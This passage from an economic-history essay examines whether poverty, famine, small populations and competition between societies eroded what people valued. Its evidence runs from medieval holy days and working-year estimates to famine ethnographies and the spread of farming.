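Catholics had to hear Mass and rest from work on holy days. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Ecclesiastical Feasts* counts 41 feasts in Gratian's collection of church law from about 1150, not counting those of each diocese's patron saints, and 45 in the papal decrees of about 1233. Together with Sundays, the 45 feasts made 85 days a year without work. In some dioceses the total was over a hundred. Pope Urban VIII cut the list to 36 feasts in 1642, which still left 85 days a year without work.

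English bishops drew up their own lists of holidays. Harvey (1972), in *Work and Festa Ferianda in Medieval England*, counts 52 holidays besides ordinary Sundays in a list from Hereford and 54 in one from Exeter, although the surviving copies of the Exeter list are unreliable. Some saints' days fell on Sundays, so someone who kept every holiday on the Hereford list had about 267 days a year left for work.

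The Byzantine empire, which included much of what is now western Turkey, had even more. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, in 1166 the emperor Manuel Comnenus recognised 66 full holy days and 27 half days, on top of Sundays. That could make 118 full days of rest, nearly a third of the year. But we can't tell from an imperial law whether farmers in Anatolia stopped work on those days.

The papal list of 1233 removed about 33 of the year's 313 weekdays from work, or roughly one in ten. The earlier calculation assumed the same reduction in work, and the population ended up about 10 per cent smaller. The Hereford list removed closer to one in seven. The effect on population must have depended on when the holidays fell, because a day of rest in January reduces a farmer's output much less than one at harvest. Many feasts fell in slack months, and on some estates the Christmas holiday lasted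 a week. But the unfree tenants of Bourton-on-the-Hill, in the Cotswolds, also had at least five holy days in August, when a day's delay could mean losing grain if the weather broke.

### How many days did people work?

ACOUP's *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVb* (2025) traces the common claim that medieval peasants worked less than modern employees to Juliet Schor's book *The Overworked American*. One of Schor's sources was a 1935 article by Nora Kenyon, which mentions a group of day labourers who worked 120 days a year. ACOUP objects that Schor picked the lowest numbers she could find, even though the historians who produced them had warned that they probably didn't cover all the work these people did.

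Most medieval wage records, such as a landlord's accounts, show how many days a man worked for that employer but not how many he worked for the neighbours or on his own strip of land. Economic historians have therefore tried to estimate the length of the working year indirectly.

Allen and Weisdorf, in *Was there an ‘Industrious Revolution’ before the Industrial Revolution?*, start from what a family needed to buy. They price a fixed basket of goods that gives each adult half a kilogram of bread and half a litre of beer a day, with some meat, cheese, cloth, candles and fuel. Their typical family eats as much as 3.25 adults. The number of days a man had to work is then

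days per year = yearly cost of the family's baskets / daily wage

A farm labourer in southern England needed about 160 days in 1500, just over 300 in 1616, around 250 in 1750 and 391, more than a full year, in 1818. By 1830 it had fallen to about 285.

This method assumes that labourers wanted the same basket in every century and stopped work once they had earned it. Whenever wages fall relative to prices, the calculated working year gets longer, whether or not anyone worked more. Allen and Weisdorf therefore compare their results with more direct estimates. The earliest, for miners in Somerset's Mendip hills who also farmed, rise from 165 days in 1433 to about 260 at the end of the sixteenth century. These estimates fit the calculated ones well, but each adds a fixed 135 days of farming to a variable number of days in the mines, so they can't show whether farm work itself took more days.

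*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) uses a different calculation, which doesn't assume living standards stayed the same. It compares records of 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year with the wages of men hired by the day. Suppose a farm servant's yearly pay, including food and lodging, was worth 600 pence, and a day labourer earned 4 pence a day. If the two jobs paid equally well over a year, the labourer must have worked 150 days.

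By this method, a labourer worked about four days a week before the Black Death, only two or three after it, and well over 300 days a year during the Industrial Revolution. The low medieval figures are the most doubtful. After the plague, daily wages rose sharply, while custom and law held back yearly pay. Workers preferred day work, and the authorities tried to force them into yearly contracts, so the two kinds of job probably didn't pay equally well. In the example, if servants earned a fifth less than day labourers, the labourer would have earned 750 pence a year and worked nearly 190 days. When Humphries and Weisdorf allow for such a gap, their estimate for the years just after the plague rises to 130 to 140 days, which is still very low.

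French evidence suggests a much longer medieval working year. Maneuvrier-Hervieu and Chambru (2024), in *Working Time, Holidays, and Labour Conditions in Early Modern Normandy*, compare religious calendars with payment records and find that 250 days was a reasonable norm for many labourers in the late Middle Ages. By the middle of the eighteenth century, 290 to 300 days was not unusual, and the working day had grown by one or two hours. Norman and English labourers belonged to the same church, so it would be surprising if the Normans worked a hundred days more. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods used.

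*The Longest Years* (Voth, 2001) estimates working hours in the eighteenth century from the testimony of witnesses in criminal trials, who often told the court what they had been doing when they saw the crime. This testimony works a little like a modern survey that asks people at random moments what they are doing. After correcting for crimes being more common at some hours than others, Voth found that 41.5 per cent of witnesses from London and northern England were at work in about 1760. Over roughly 17 waking hours a day and 365 days, that comes to 2,576 hours of work a year. The figure was 3,328 hours for 1800 and 3,356 for 1830. If a working day lasted eleven hours, the working year grew from about 234 days in 1760 to about 303 in 1800.

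This increase could have been anything from 138 to 1,422 hours between 1760 and 1830. Witnesses' accounts also aren't a random sample of what people were doing. A shopkeeper is likely to see a theft from her shop because she works there, which makes total working hours look too long. Most of the witnesses were men, and women who testified at London's Old Bailey did only slightly more paid work around 1830 than in the 1750s.

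| Source | How it infers the working year | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Weisdorf, farm labourers | Cost of a fixed basket divided by daily wage | 160 days in 1500 | 305 days in 1616, 391 in 1818 |
| Humphries and Weisdorf, unskilled men | Yearly pay divided by daily wage | Under 150 days in the Middle Ages | Well over 300 days during industrialisation |
| Maneuvrier-Hervieu and Chambru, Normandy | Religious calendars and payment records | About 250 days in the late Middle Ages | Often 290–300 days by 1750 |
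| Voth, mostly men | Share of court witnesses who were at work | 2,576 hours in 1760 | 3,328 hours in 1800 |

In all four, the later working year is much longer than the earlier one, but they leave a gap of about a hundred days in the Middle Ages that holy days can't explain. Even a labourer who kept every feast on the Hereford list could have worked 267 days a year. If he worked for wages on only 150, he had more than a hundred other weekdays, which he could have spent working his own land, looking for a job, or drinking at the alehouse.

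How much a family could buy also depends on the number of days worked. The earlier calculation from Clark's wheat wages assumed 250 days of work a year, which left a family in 1400 with half its income after food. At 150 days, the same wages would have bought about 7.4 pounds of wheat a day, of which the family ate six, leaving less than a fifth of its income for clothes, candles and feasts.

### Did people work more from need or for new goods?

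The historian Jan de Vries calls the lengthening of the working year an industrious revolution. In his view, people gave up leisure to earn money for tea, sugar, books, clocks and other new goods. If he is right, they exchanged their holidays for things they wanted more, but if they worked longer because bread had become expensive, hardship forced them to give up their holidays.

Allen and Weisdorf think that both happened, but to different people. They estimate how many days of work it took to buy a basket that contains none of the new goods. For farm labourers, that number rose about as much as the days they actually seem to have worked, so there is no sign that they had extra earnings to spend on clocks. For London building workers, it fell from about 275 days a year to 140 between 1600 and 1750, while direct estimates suggest that the days they actually worked rose to more than 300.

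The case that hardship made farm labourers work more is weaker than it looks. For the late eighteenth century, it depends partly on Voth's estimates for agriculture, which come from 19 witnesses around 1750, 35 around 1800 and 25 around 1830. In the seventeenth century, the basket became somewhat easier to afford after 1616, so labourers who worked only as much as they had to should have taken more time off. But the direct estimates that Allen and Weisdorf use for comparison rise from 266 days of work a year in the first half of the century to 286 in the years 1700 to 1732. Either farm workers had also begun to want more than the basket, or free time was hard to get back once they had lost it.

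London's builders may have worked more because their wives and children could no longer find paid work. Allen and Weisdorf calculate that this could explain the whole increase only if women and children had earned 70 per cent of the family's income in 1600, which they consider far too high. But they compare earnings in 1600 and 1800 without adjusting for the rise in prices, so the share needed would have been lower.

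More work may also have become available. The Economic History Society's *How many days a year did people work in England* cites the historian John Hatcher's view that nobody before the Industrial Revolution could have found 270 days of paid work a year. Stephenson (2025), in *Industriousness and precarity*, shows why. At St Paul's Cathedral in the first decade of the eighteenth century, one team of masons worked about 45 per cent fewer days from January to March than in the summer. On many building sites, men often turned up for only three or four days a week, and they could lose time looking for the next job. Early factories offered steady work and required workers to attend regularly.

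A mason without work in February had time for a feast but might not have had the money. If factories replaced such idle weeks with paid work, the working year could grow by dozens of days without anyone giving up a holiday they valued. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether English workers chose to work more or had no alternative.

Men do seem to have observed fewer holidays over time. Around 1760, male Londoners were less likely to work on Mondays and public holidays than on other days, but by 1800 this difference had disappeared. However, 16 of the 46 holidays in the calendar used for this finding were royal family birthdays or anniversaries connected with George II's accession. People who stopped celebrating those after the king died had not necessarily become less devout or less fond of festivals.

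### What did the great churches cost?

Between 700 and 1500, western Europeans built and rebuilt churches on an enormous scale. Rijpma, Buringh and colleagues, in *Church building and the economy during Europe’s ‘Age of the Cathedrals’, 700-1500*, assembled the construction histories of about 1,100 major churches. They use church building as an index of economic activity because it required large revenues, many workers and confidence in the future. For the same reason, church building is hard to use as a measure of devotion. A century with twice as much building might have had twice as many people, or richer bishops, and spent the same share of its income on churches.

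Estimates of that share differ widely. *How Much did the Gothic Churches Cost?* puts it at 21.5 per cent of the Paris Basin's economy between 1100 and 1250, when the church built over 1,400 Gothic churches there. *Megastructures of the Middle Ages* (2008) also describes a great building boom in these years, but puts all construction, including houses, mills and castles, at perhaps 5 per cent of the economy.

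The higher figure is very hard to believe. Suppose the Paris Basin had only a million people, and a third of them worked full time. If 21.5 per cent of their work went to churches for 150 years, each of the 1,400 churches would have taken about 7,700 person-years, or a hundred people working for 77 years. A few cathedrals may have needed that much, but most churches were far smaller. A larger population would make the figure even less plausible.

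A similar calculation for England gives a tiny share of labour. The English built 26 cathedrals and about seventy other large churches between 1100 and 1400. If each took a hundred workers fifty years, about 1,600 people would have been working on them at any time. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that England had about 1.5 million working men in the late thirteenth century, so this was about one in a thousand. Quarrying, carting and glassmaking might have tripled the number, and the thousands of parish churches would add more. But the cathedrals and other large churches probably took well under 1 per cent of the country's labour. Holy days took up at least ten times that share of weekdays.

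Masons also bought bread with their wages, so they could raise children like anyone else. In the Malthusian model, building reduced the population because it took masons and carters away from growing food.

### What peasants chose and what others took

A bishop who spent his rents on a new choir was using money that peasants had earned, so the choir shows his values rather than theirs. Tithes don't show what farmers valued either, because farmers had to pay them whether they were devout or not. In principle, tithes took a tenth of a farmer's crops and young animals, the same share of output that the invented families in the earlier example gave to their festivals. Not all of it went to worship, since tithes also fed the clergy and in some places went to lay landlords.

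Compulsion also protects a practice from selection, because thrifty families can't get ahead by skipping something that everyone has to pay for. The same is true of enforced holy days. *From rite to right*, a thesis on medieval English holy days, reports that church courts prosecuted people who worked on feast days, which shows that some people preferred to work. Such enforcement can keep a custom going for centuries even if many families would drop it.

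Holy days could also be expensive for people who had no say in them. In the fifteenth century, the theologians Jean Gerson and Nicolas de Clémanges complained that there were too many feasts and that these oppressed the poor. Harvey cites an example of lost wages from the building accounts of Henry III, in which masons lost 4 pence for each of two feast days in one fortnight. They kept their pay for a third feast, so the king and the masons shared the cost of the holidays. Four of the masons worked on one of the three days and earned 4 pence each.

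Tenants who owed labour to a lord had the opposite incentive. When a feast fell on a day they owed him, the lord lost a day's labour and they lost nothing. At Bourton, some tenants owed four days of work a week. One year the manor refused them three feasts that it had recognised in other years, all on days when they owed work. On another manor, the lord and tenants fought over holidays for years. *From rite to right* argues that holy days became a right that limited masters' power over their servants. Tenants may have defended such a right out of piety or because they wanted a day away from the lord's fields.

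The same caution applies to other kinds of leave. Durham University's *Medieval peasants enjoyed a surprising range of sick, annual and bereavement leave* reports that sick tenants of Ramsey Abbey could miss the work they owed on the abbey's land for up to a year and a day. But their own crops still needed weeding during that time.

The best evidence of choice comes from holidays that people kept when they no longer had to. In the eighteenth century the church demoted many of Austria's feasts to half holy days, on which people had to hear Mass but could work. Pope Clement XIV then abolished the half days. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, country people went on observing them anyway, and they became known as *Bauernfeiertage*, or peasant holy days. These farmers could have worked without breaking any church rule, though they may have worried about what their neighbours would think.

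English labourers after the Black Death may have made a similar choice. Allen and Weisdorf quote the historian Christopher Dyer, who thinks it plausible that workers between 1349 and 1520 aimed to earn a set amount of cash or goods and stopped working once they had it. If so, they valued free time more than extra possessions, but we don't know how much of that time they spent on festivals.

### Festivals on a dollar a day

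The very poor of recent times are easier to study, because researchers can ask them what they buy. In *The Economic Lives of the Poor* (2007), the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo used household surveys from several countries and found that many people living on about a dollar a day spent money on weddings, funerals and religious festivals when they could have bought more food. A single wedding in rural India or funeral in South Africa can cost a family so much that it has to borrow.

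This spending is better evidence of what poor people want than a cathedral is, because no tithe collector takes the money. There is still some social pressure, though. The in-laws may look down on parents who hold a cheap wedding, and a family may pay for a large funeral mainly because the neighbours expect one.

These households are as poor as many medieval labourers, or poorer, but most of them don't live in a Malthusian equilibrium. The invented society described earlier had 30 + 5*y* births and 50 − 5*y* deaths a year per thousand people at income *y*, so its population was stable at an income of 2. Suppose that vaccines and clean water prevent 15 deaths per thousand at every level of income. People with an income of 2 still have 40 births per thousand but now only 25 deaths, so their numbers grow by 1.5 per cent a year. Subsistence income has dropped from 2 to 0.5, so they live far above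 it even though they are no richer than before.

Many poor countries have gone through something like this since the mid-twentieth century. Their people can also buy cheap factory goods, and many receive money from relatives in cities. Their festivals are therefore good evidence that poverty alone doesn't force people to give up celebration, but much weaker evidence about selection. A family that holds a lavish wedding may still miss some meals, but it is less likely to lose a child as a result than it would have been in 1300, so families that hold modest weddings gain less of an advantage in surviving children.

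## What did people give up when food ran short or numbers collapsed?

Food shortages test the deprivation explanation more directly than wedding debts do, because families that borrow for a wedding usually expect to eat next month. If people keep up a practice only while they have food to spare, they should cut back on it as food runs short and resume it after a good harvest. Gifts of food are the simplest practice to start with because each gift leaves the giver with less food.

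### Claims on other people's food

The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari have a gift system called *hxaro*. Two partners, who may live several days' walk apart, give each other beads, arrows, clothes or tools. The recipient waits weeks or months before giving something back, and the delay keeps the relationship open. If the nuts fail or a water hole dries up, a family can go and live with a partner whose area has more food or water. Polly Wiessner, who also recorded the Ju/'hoansi's conversations by firelight, saw hxaro as a way to pool risk over a large area. Threading beads for a distant partner can therefore help a family get food in a shortage, even if it looks like mere decoration for years.

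Many societies have customs with a similar effect. In 2018 Carol Ember and colleagues tested whether such customs are associated with scarcity. According to Ringen, Duda and Jaeggi (2019), in *The evolution of daily food sharing*, Ember's team found that customs of sharing beyond the household existed throughout the non-industrial world and were associated with hazards that occasionally destroy food. Only about a third of the societies shared food daily, and daily sharing was not associated with the hazards.

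*Resource Stress Predicts Changes in Religious Belief and Increases in Sharing Behavior* (Skoggard, Ember and colleagues, 2020), a later study of 96 cultures, also found more sharing where food supplies were less secure. People in these places were more likely to believe that gods control the weather, but this belief didn't predict sharing, so fear of the gods probably doesn't explain why people in drought-prone places share. Scarcity doesn't make people kinder to everyone, since the same hazards predict more frequent warfare in societies without a state (conference abstract, Cultural Evolution Society, 2024).

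These studies compare societies, and a people who have lived with droughts for centuries have had time to develop customs for them, so the studies don't show that anyone gives away more food during a drought. *Environmental heterogeneity and commodity sharing in smallholder agroecosystems* suggests the opposite, since the households in that study gave most just after the harvest, when their stores were full. Poor people may also have weak claims on others. *Sharing-based social capital associated with harvest production and wealth* found that in a Canadian Arctic settlement, most reciprocal sharing was among the most productive hunters, and ties to other households did little to make up for poverty.

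Security can undermine sharing too. Ringen and colleagues found daily sharing in 19 of 73 societies. In their model, an otherwise average egalitarian society that neither stored food nor relied on outside trade for it had a 50 per cent chance of sharing daily. Adding storage, trade and social ranks cut the chance to 2 per cent. Keeping livestock was also associated with less sharing. The sample is small and describes each society at only one time, so it can't show that any society stopped sharing when it began storing food. If some did, they gave up a generous custom as their food supply became more reliable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if deprivation were the cause.

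### Earthquakes, war and religion

Disasters that frighten people without starving them seem to make them more religious. Bentzen (2018), in *Acts of God?*, compared surveys of the same districts before and after earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more. The main comparison left out districts with an epicentre inside their borders, so it mostly measures the response of people who lived near an earthquake but hadn't lost their homes. On a scale of 0 to 100, the importance people gave to God in their lives rose by 7.6 points more in districts near an earthquake than in other districts. The rise was larger where earthquakes were rare. Church Times quotes Bentzen as saying the effect lasts six to twelve years.

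The size of this effect is uncertain. Earthquakes struck in only 39 of the 366 cases, and the margin of error runs from about 3 to 12 points. Before any adjustment, the importance of God rose by 1.8 points in the districts near an earthquake and fell by 0.2 in the others, so most of the 7.6 points depends on how Bentzen adjusted for country, year and other differences. Bentzen also concludes that earthquakes left churchgoing unchanged, but the estimate, a rise of 3.4 points, is too imprecise to rule out either no change or a rise as large as the one in belief. Churchgoing matters here because it takes time, whereas a person can believe more strongly without giving anything up.

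The evidence from wars covers religious practice. *War increases religiosity* (Henrich, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,709 people in 71 villages in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan, five to thirteen years after civil conflicts. It asked about deaths, injuries, abductions and lost property. People who had suffered more were more likely to belong to a religious group than those who had suffered less, by 12 percentage points in Sierra Leone, 14 in Uganda and 41 in Tajikistan. Differences remained among people from the same village, and they were more consistent for religious groups than for sports teams, savings clubs or other associations. Ugandans who had suffered more in the war also went to church more often.

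The fighters may have targeted people who were already devout. This is less likely because Henrich and colleagues found similar results among people who had been too young to be community leaders when the war began, but they had no surveys from before the wars. Henrich told Farrow (2019, *War and religion*) that the effect grows over time. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from comparing three countries, and only Tajikistan, where the war had ended longest ago, stands out.

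### What starving people stop doing

In 1980 the anthropologist Robert Dirks reviewed accounts of famines around the world and divided the social response into three stages, which he called alarm, resistance and exhaustion. Thomas, Paine and Brenton combined his sequence with another review of the subject.

| Stage | Sharing | Leadership and ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Rises above its normal level, and people revive ties with distant relatives and friends | People look to leaders for help, and stories about proper behaviour in hard times hold the group together |
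| Resistance | Shrinks to close relatives, while the poor, the chronically ill and the old lose their share | Leaders who claim sole contact with the supernatural gain power |
| Exhaustion | Becomes unequal even within households, and some families sell, expel or abandon children and old people | Leaders lose their function, much ritual stops, and people become fatalistic |

In this sequence, sharing rises at first and collapses later, rather than falling steadily from the start. Observers who saw only the first months of a famine would therefore disagree with those who saw only the end about whether hunger makes people generous or heartless. Thomas and colleagues note that some sharing often continues even near the end.

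The last stage also threatens practices that require no food, such as singing and dancing, because starving people avoid unnecessary movement and sit or lie in positions that save energy.

Famine can also reward hard-heartedness. Thomas and colleagues cite Michael Watts's description of food shortages among Hausa farmers in northern Nigeria. Poor farmers sold their animals, pledged their land and borrowed grain at ruinous rates. Rich farmers who had kept their grain lent it out, bought the animals cheaply and ended up with more land. If their children took after them, selection would favour stinginess, though people who had refused to share might find few others willing to help them in the next crisis.

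The effects of hunger in a famine are hard to separate from those of fear, grief and disease. An experiment at the University of Minnesota during the Second World War came closer to isolating them. The physiologist Ancel Keys put 36 conscientious objectors on about half their normal food for six months, then gradually increased their rations. According to Anthropology News, the men lost more than a quarter of their weight and became weak, depressed, quarrelsome, withdrawn and obsessed with food. Keys and his colleagues also recorded that they joked less, lost interest in sex and could no longer concentrate on the studies and causes they had cared about. Some collected cookbooks and talked of becoming chefs.

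These men were safe and housed, and they did not have to search for food. They could still have told jokes or read novels, but many of them no longer wanted to. Hunger had therefore suppressed the interests themselves, which mostly returned, slowly, once the men could eat as much as they liked.

Most people can't stay in this condition for long in a Malthusian equilibrium. Starving women often stop menstruating, and starving people die of infections they would otherwise survive, so births fall far below deaths. So, at least for most people in most years, subsistence income must be well above the level at which people stop joking.

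### The Ik, "the loveless people"

The most famous case of hunger supposedly destroying a people's values comes from the Ik of Uganda's north-eastern mountains. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them from 1964 to 1967 and published *The Mountain People* in 1972. He wrote that the Ik had been mobile hunter-gatherers until outsiders hemmed them in and forced them to settle, and that they had become unfriendly, uncharitable and mean. According to Scientific American's *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*, he also reported that people abandoned young children to starve and snatched food from the old.

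Turnbull believed that the Ik had adapted to scarcity by developing a culture of selfishness. He thought this culture was so dangerous that he proposed rounding the Ik up, dividing them into groups of about ten without regard to kinship, and scattering them across Uganda so that the culture would die out. Turnbull's book reached a large audience. Margaret Mead praised it, Richard Dawkins cited the Ik's "utter selfishness" in *The Selfish Gene*, and the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it.

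If Turnbull was right, this was an extreme case of value erosion, since people had lost even their love for their own children and the loss had become part of their culture. But his visit coincided with a severe famine. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues point out in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020) that drought struck in 1965 and 1966, that several children and elders whom Turnbull knew died of hunger, and that the Ik still remember 1966 as an especially terrible year. They argue that he mistook the exhaustion stage of a famine for a culture, though they don't dismiss what he saw.

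The linguist Bernd Heine was the first to challenge Turnbull's account from his own fieldwork with the Ik. He stayed with them in early 1983 and sometimes felt he was dealing with "an entirely different people". The Ik had been through another famine and a cholera epidemic only two years earlier. So either kindness had recovered quickly, or much of it had survived and Turnbull had not seen it.

Cathryn Townsend lived among the Ik in 2016 and returned in the next two years. She saw households share food, beer, clothes and money every day. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and many believe that spirits of the earth bring misfortune to people who don't. They consider it normal to share more in the dry season, which they call the hunger season. One man explained that someone who kept his whole granary would still run out, and that nobody would then help him. One Ik community took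 in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, herders who often raid the Ik.

Townsend and colleagues then tested the generosity of 120 adults with a game. Each player received 2,000 Ugandan shillings in coins, about a day's wage, and could give any part of it to an unknown member of the community. Of the four groups of thirty, one heard only the basic instructions. The researchers told the second group that the recipient was in need, asked the third about the earth spirits before the game, and did both with the fourth.

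Players who heard only the basic instructions gave away 23 per cent on average. Those who heard about both the needy recipient and the spirits gave significantly more, but hearing about only one of them made no clear difference. The average across all four groups was about 30 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in a large collection of such experiments, mostly with Western players.

The Ik gave an average of 23 per cent, well below the 35 per cent average in 17 studies with similar instructions, most of them outside the West. Townsend and colleagues consider the Ik normal because a new study could be expected to find an average between 19 and 52 per cent, but that range is wide enough to include a fairly selfish people. Ik players most often gave nothing. But giving cash anonymously is not much like village life. Wiessner found that the Ju/'hoansi were also rather selfish in such games, although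 they share constantly at home.

Townsend's daily observations are therefore better evidence than the game. They refute Turnbull's claim that the Ik had a lasting culture of selfishness, but they were made fifty years after the famine, so they don't show how selfish people were in 1966. If Turnbull described that year accurately, hunger led people to neglect even their children for a time, and they recovered their values when food returned.

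### The Sirionó

The American anthropologist Allan Holmberg drew a similar conclusion after living with the Sirionó of eastern Bolivia in the early 1940s. He described them as hungry much of the time and preoccupied with food. They quarrelled over meat, hid it from relatives and sometimes ate at night so that nobody would ask for a share. They had no musical instruments and very little decorative art, though they sang and danced. Holmberg thought that the constant search for food had left them neither the time nor the energy to develop a richer culture.

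Later researchers, above all the anthropologist Allyn Stearman, studied what had happened to the Sirionó before Holmberg arrived. Smallpox and influenza had killed a large part of the population in the previous decades. Ranchers had taken land and attacked those who resisted, and many survivors had worked on ranches or in government camps under conditions close to slavery. The people Holmberg met in the forest were refugees from this disaster, though he had taken them for an example of how people had lived since the Stone Age.

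This revision changes the explanation more than the observations. The Sirionó may well have been as hungry and quarrelsome as Holmberg wrote. But hunger, flight and the death of most of the older people all happened together, and any of them could explain why the Sirionó had no drums. The Sirionó also couldn't make fire, so they carried burning wood from camp to camp. Hunger doesn't explain that well, because hungry people still need to cook.

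### Killing infants and leaving the old

Parents in many poor societies have killed newborn babies, and some mobile foragers have killed old people or left them behind. These practices look like some of the clearest cases of poverty overriding a value, but they were much more common in some societies than in others. The demographer Nancy Howell recorded only a handful of infanticides among hundreds of Ju/'hoansi births. In the 1920s, the explorer Knud Rasmussen interviewed Netsilik Inuit mothers in Arctic Canada who had killed a large share of their daughters. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that before the Aché of Paraguay settled on reservations, homicide within the group was a major cause of death among their children, especially those who had lost a parent.

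Historians have fewer reliable counts of infanticide among farmers, because parents could disguise a killing as an accident or leave a baby at a church door. A shortage of girls in a census can suggest infanticide, but it can also mean that parents fed daughters less or didn't report them.

Famine explains only some of these deaths. A Ju/'hoansi mother nursed each child for several years and carried it on long walks, so a second baby born too soon could endanger the first. If she killed the newborn to keep the older child alive, poverty had forced a terrible choice on her, but she had not stopped caring about her children. But the Netsilik preference for sons and the Aché's treatment of orphans were customs that applied in ordinary years, and other foragers with as little to spare didn't share them.

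The abandonment of old people raises a similar problem. A band that has to move to find food may be unable to carry someone who can't walk. Some bands carried them anyway. If Trinkaus is right that the older child at Sunghir was bedridden, a band in ice-age Russia cared for a disabled child for years and then buried that child with thousands of ivory beads. People abandoned the old when they believed they had no alternative, and they may have grieved over it. This would count as erosion in the sense that worried Bostrom only if they had also stopped minding.

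### The Northern Aché lose dance and lullabies

Values that hunger suppresses seem to return when people can eat again, but a practice can also disappear permanently. *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché* (Singh and Hill, 2025) reports that during 122 months of fieldwork between 1977 and 2020, Hill never saw the Northern Aché dance or sing to a baby. According to UC Davis' *Study suggests dance and lullabies aren't universal human behaviors*, adults sang alone, except when singing hymns they learned from missionaries. Men sang mostly about hunting, and women about dead loved ones.

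The Northern Aché probably danced once. *This Indigenous Group Doesn't Sing to Babies or Dance* (Tarita, 2025) reports that their close relatives, the Southern Aché, still dance and make music in groups. The Northern Aché also lost shamanism, gardening and the ability to make fire. Singh and Hill think most of these losses happened when the population shrank. They say the losses may also have happened later, after the Northern Aché moved to reservations, since puberty ceremonies and hunting magic disappeared then.

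Poverty can't easily explain why the Aché lost lullabies. Singing one uses no food, and a parent can do it while doing something else. Lullabies also help to calm babies, so selection shouldn't have removed them. Aché parents still calmed their babies with playful talk, smiles and funny faces, but they had lost one way of doing it. Similarly, they kept using fire after they had forgotten how to make it.

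Small numbers explain some of these losses better than others. Suppose one adult in twenty is a shaman and an epidemic leaves twenty survivors at random. The chance that no shaman survives is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 per cent. But if nineteen adults in twenty know a lullaby, the chance that no survivor knows one is practically zero. Something else must have stopped the survivors from singing and dancing for long enough that children grew up without either. People in mourning may not have wanted to dance, and people hiding from raiders may have kept quiet. Nobody recorded what happened, so these are guesses.

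### Tools lost in Tasmania and Greenland

Joseph Henrich, who later studied war and religion, proposed in 2004 that a population can lose skills through its small size alone. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few get lucky or have a better idea and surpass their model. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. The average skill changes in each generation by

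−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* measures how far copies typically fall short, *β* measures how much they vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. Skill declines if *N* is below *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 0.577</sup>. For an easy skill, with *α* five times *β*, about 83 people are enough to maintain it. For a difficult one, with *α* nine times *β*, it takes about 4,550.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, the island had a few thousand people and one of the simplest toolkits ever described. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older layers but not in later ones, and the Tasmanians had also stopped catching scaled fish. Henrich argues that the population was too small to maintain the more difficult skills.

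The anthropologist Dwight Read objected to both Henrich's model and his Tasmanian example. He argued that people don't simply imitate the best craftsman they know, and that Henrich's formula doesn't apply to populations that learn in other ways. When he compared forager societies, the complexity of their tools depended more on the environment and on how often people moved than on population size. On this view, the Tasmanians made simple tools because they didn't need more complex ones. They could get plenty of fat from seals and seabirds, so giving up fish may have been a sensible choice. Some of the mainland Australian tools that the Tasmanians lacked may never have reached the island.

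What the Tasmanians kept is as relevant to value erosion as what they lost. Europeans who visited them described dances and songs, and the women made necklaces from tiny polished shells, as some of their descendants still do. Their tools became simpler over thousands of years, but the rest of their culture was not reduced to work. If Henrich is right, the reason may be that bad copying does less harm to a dance, which is still a dance when a step is forgotten, than to a fish hook.

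The Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland are a clearer example of loss through small numbers. They numbered at most a few hundred and had no contact with other Inuit. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, who knew how to make the most complicated equipment. The survivors had no kayaks, bows and arrows or pronged fishing spears, so they could hardly hunt caribou or catch the fish in their rivers.

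This loss must have led to hunger rather than resulted from it. In Clark's model, the survivors of an epidemic should eat better because each has more land, but the Polar Inuit had lost much of their ability to use their land and water. Competition didn't cause the loss either, since they had no neighbours. Some archaeologists suspect that colder seas had already made kayaks less useful. But when a party of Inuit from Baffin Island reached them in the early 1860s, the Polar Inuit learned the old skills from the newcomers and began building kayaks and hunting caribou again.

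## Did competition between societies change what people valued?

The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks without any rivals, but most peoples had rivals. Over the past twelve thousand years, nearly all foragers either lost their land to farmers or became farmers. If competition between groups destroys things people care about, we should see this in the spread of farming.

### Did anyone choose farming?

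Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses farming as an example of competition pushing the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. An acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of wild plants and game, so farmers could live more densely than foragers. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and the foragers moved away, died or started farming. Over thousands of years, almost everyone became a farmer.

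Assadi thinks most people would have refused this outcome if they could have, because early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. But nobody in the Stone Age could organise a worldwide agreement to stay foragers. Jared Diamond has called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake, since no one chose it.

Assadi argues that a family who chose to sow barley beside a marsh wasn't choosing a world of peasants and landlords. The pace of the change supports this, because it was too slow for any generation to have seen where it was heading. Morris (2022), in *Stop Making Sense*, reports that in the Near East domesticated plants took about three thousand years to rise from under 20 per cent of the plant remains at archaeological sites to over 80 per cent, and that people often drifted back to wild food.

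The health evidence is less uniform than Diamond's verdict suggests. Bowles and Bogaard (2023), in *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies?*, note that early farmers were not shorter and sicker everywhere. The economist Samuel Bowles also pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that farmers may have been unhealthy because they lived close to one another and to their animals. If so, they were still worse off, but their poor health would not show that farming was a poor way to get food.

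### Less food for an hour's work

To find out whether early farming was more productive than foraging, Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, compared five forager populations with fifteen that grew cereals using hand tools. He counted the time people spent husking and grinding, and allowed for seed and for grain lost in storage. An hour of work brought foragers about 1,660 kilocalories on average and farmers about 1,040. After he adjusted for the risk of crop failure and the long wait for the harvest, farming returned just under three-fifths as much as foraging.

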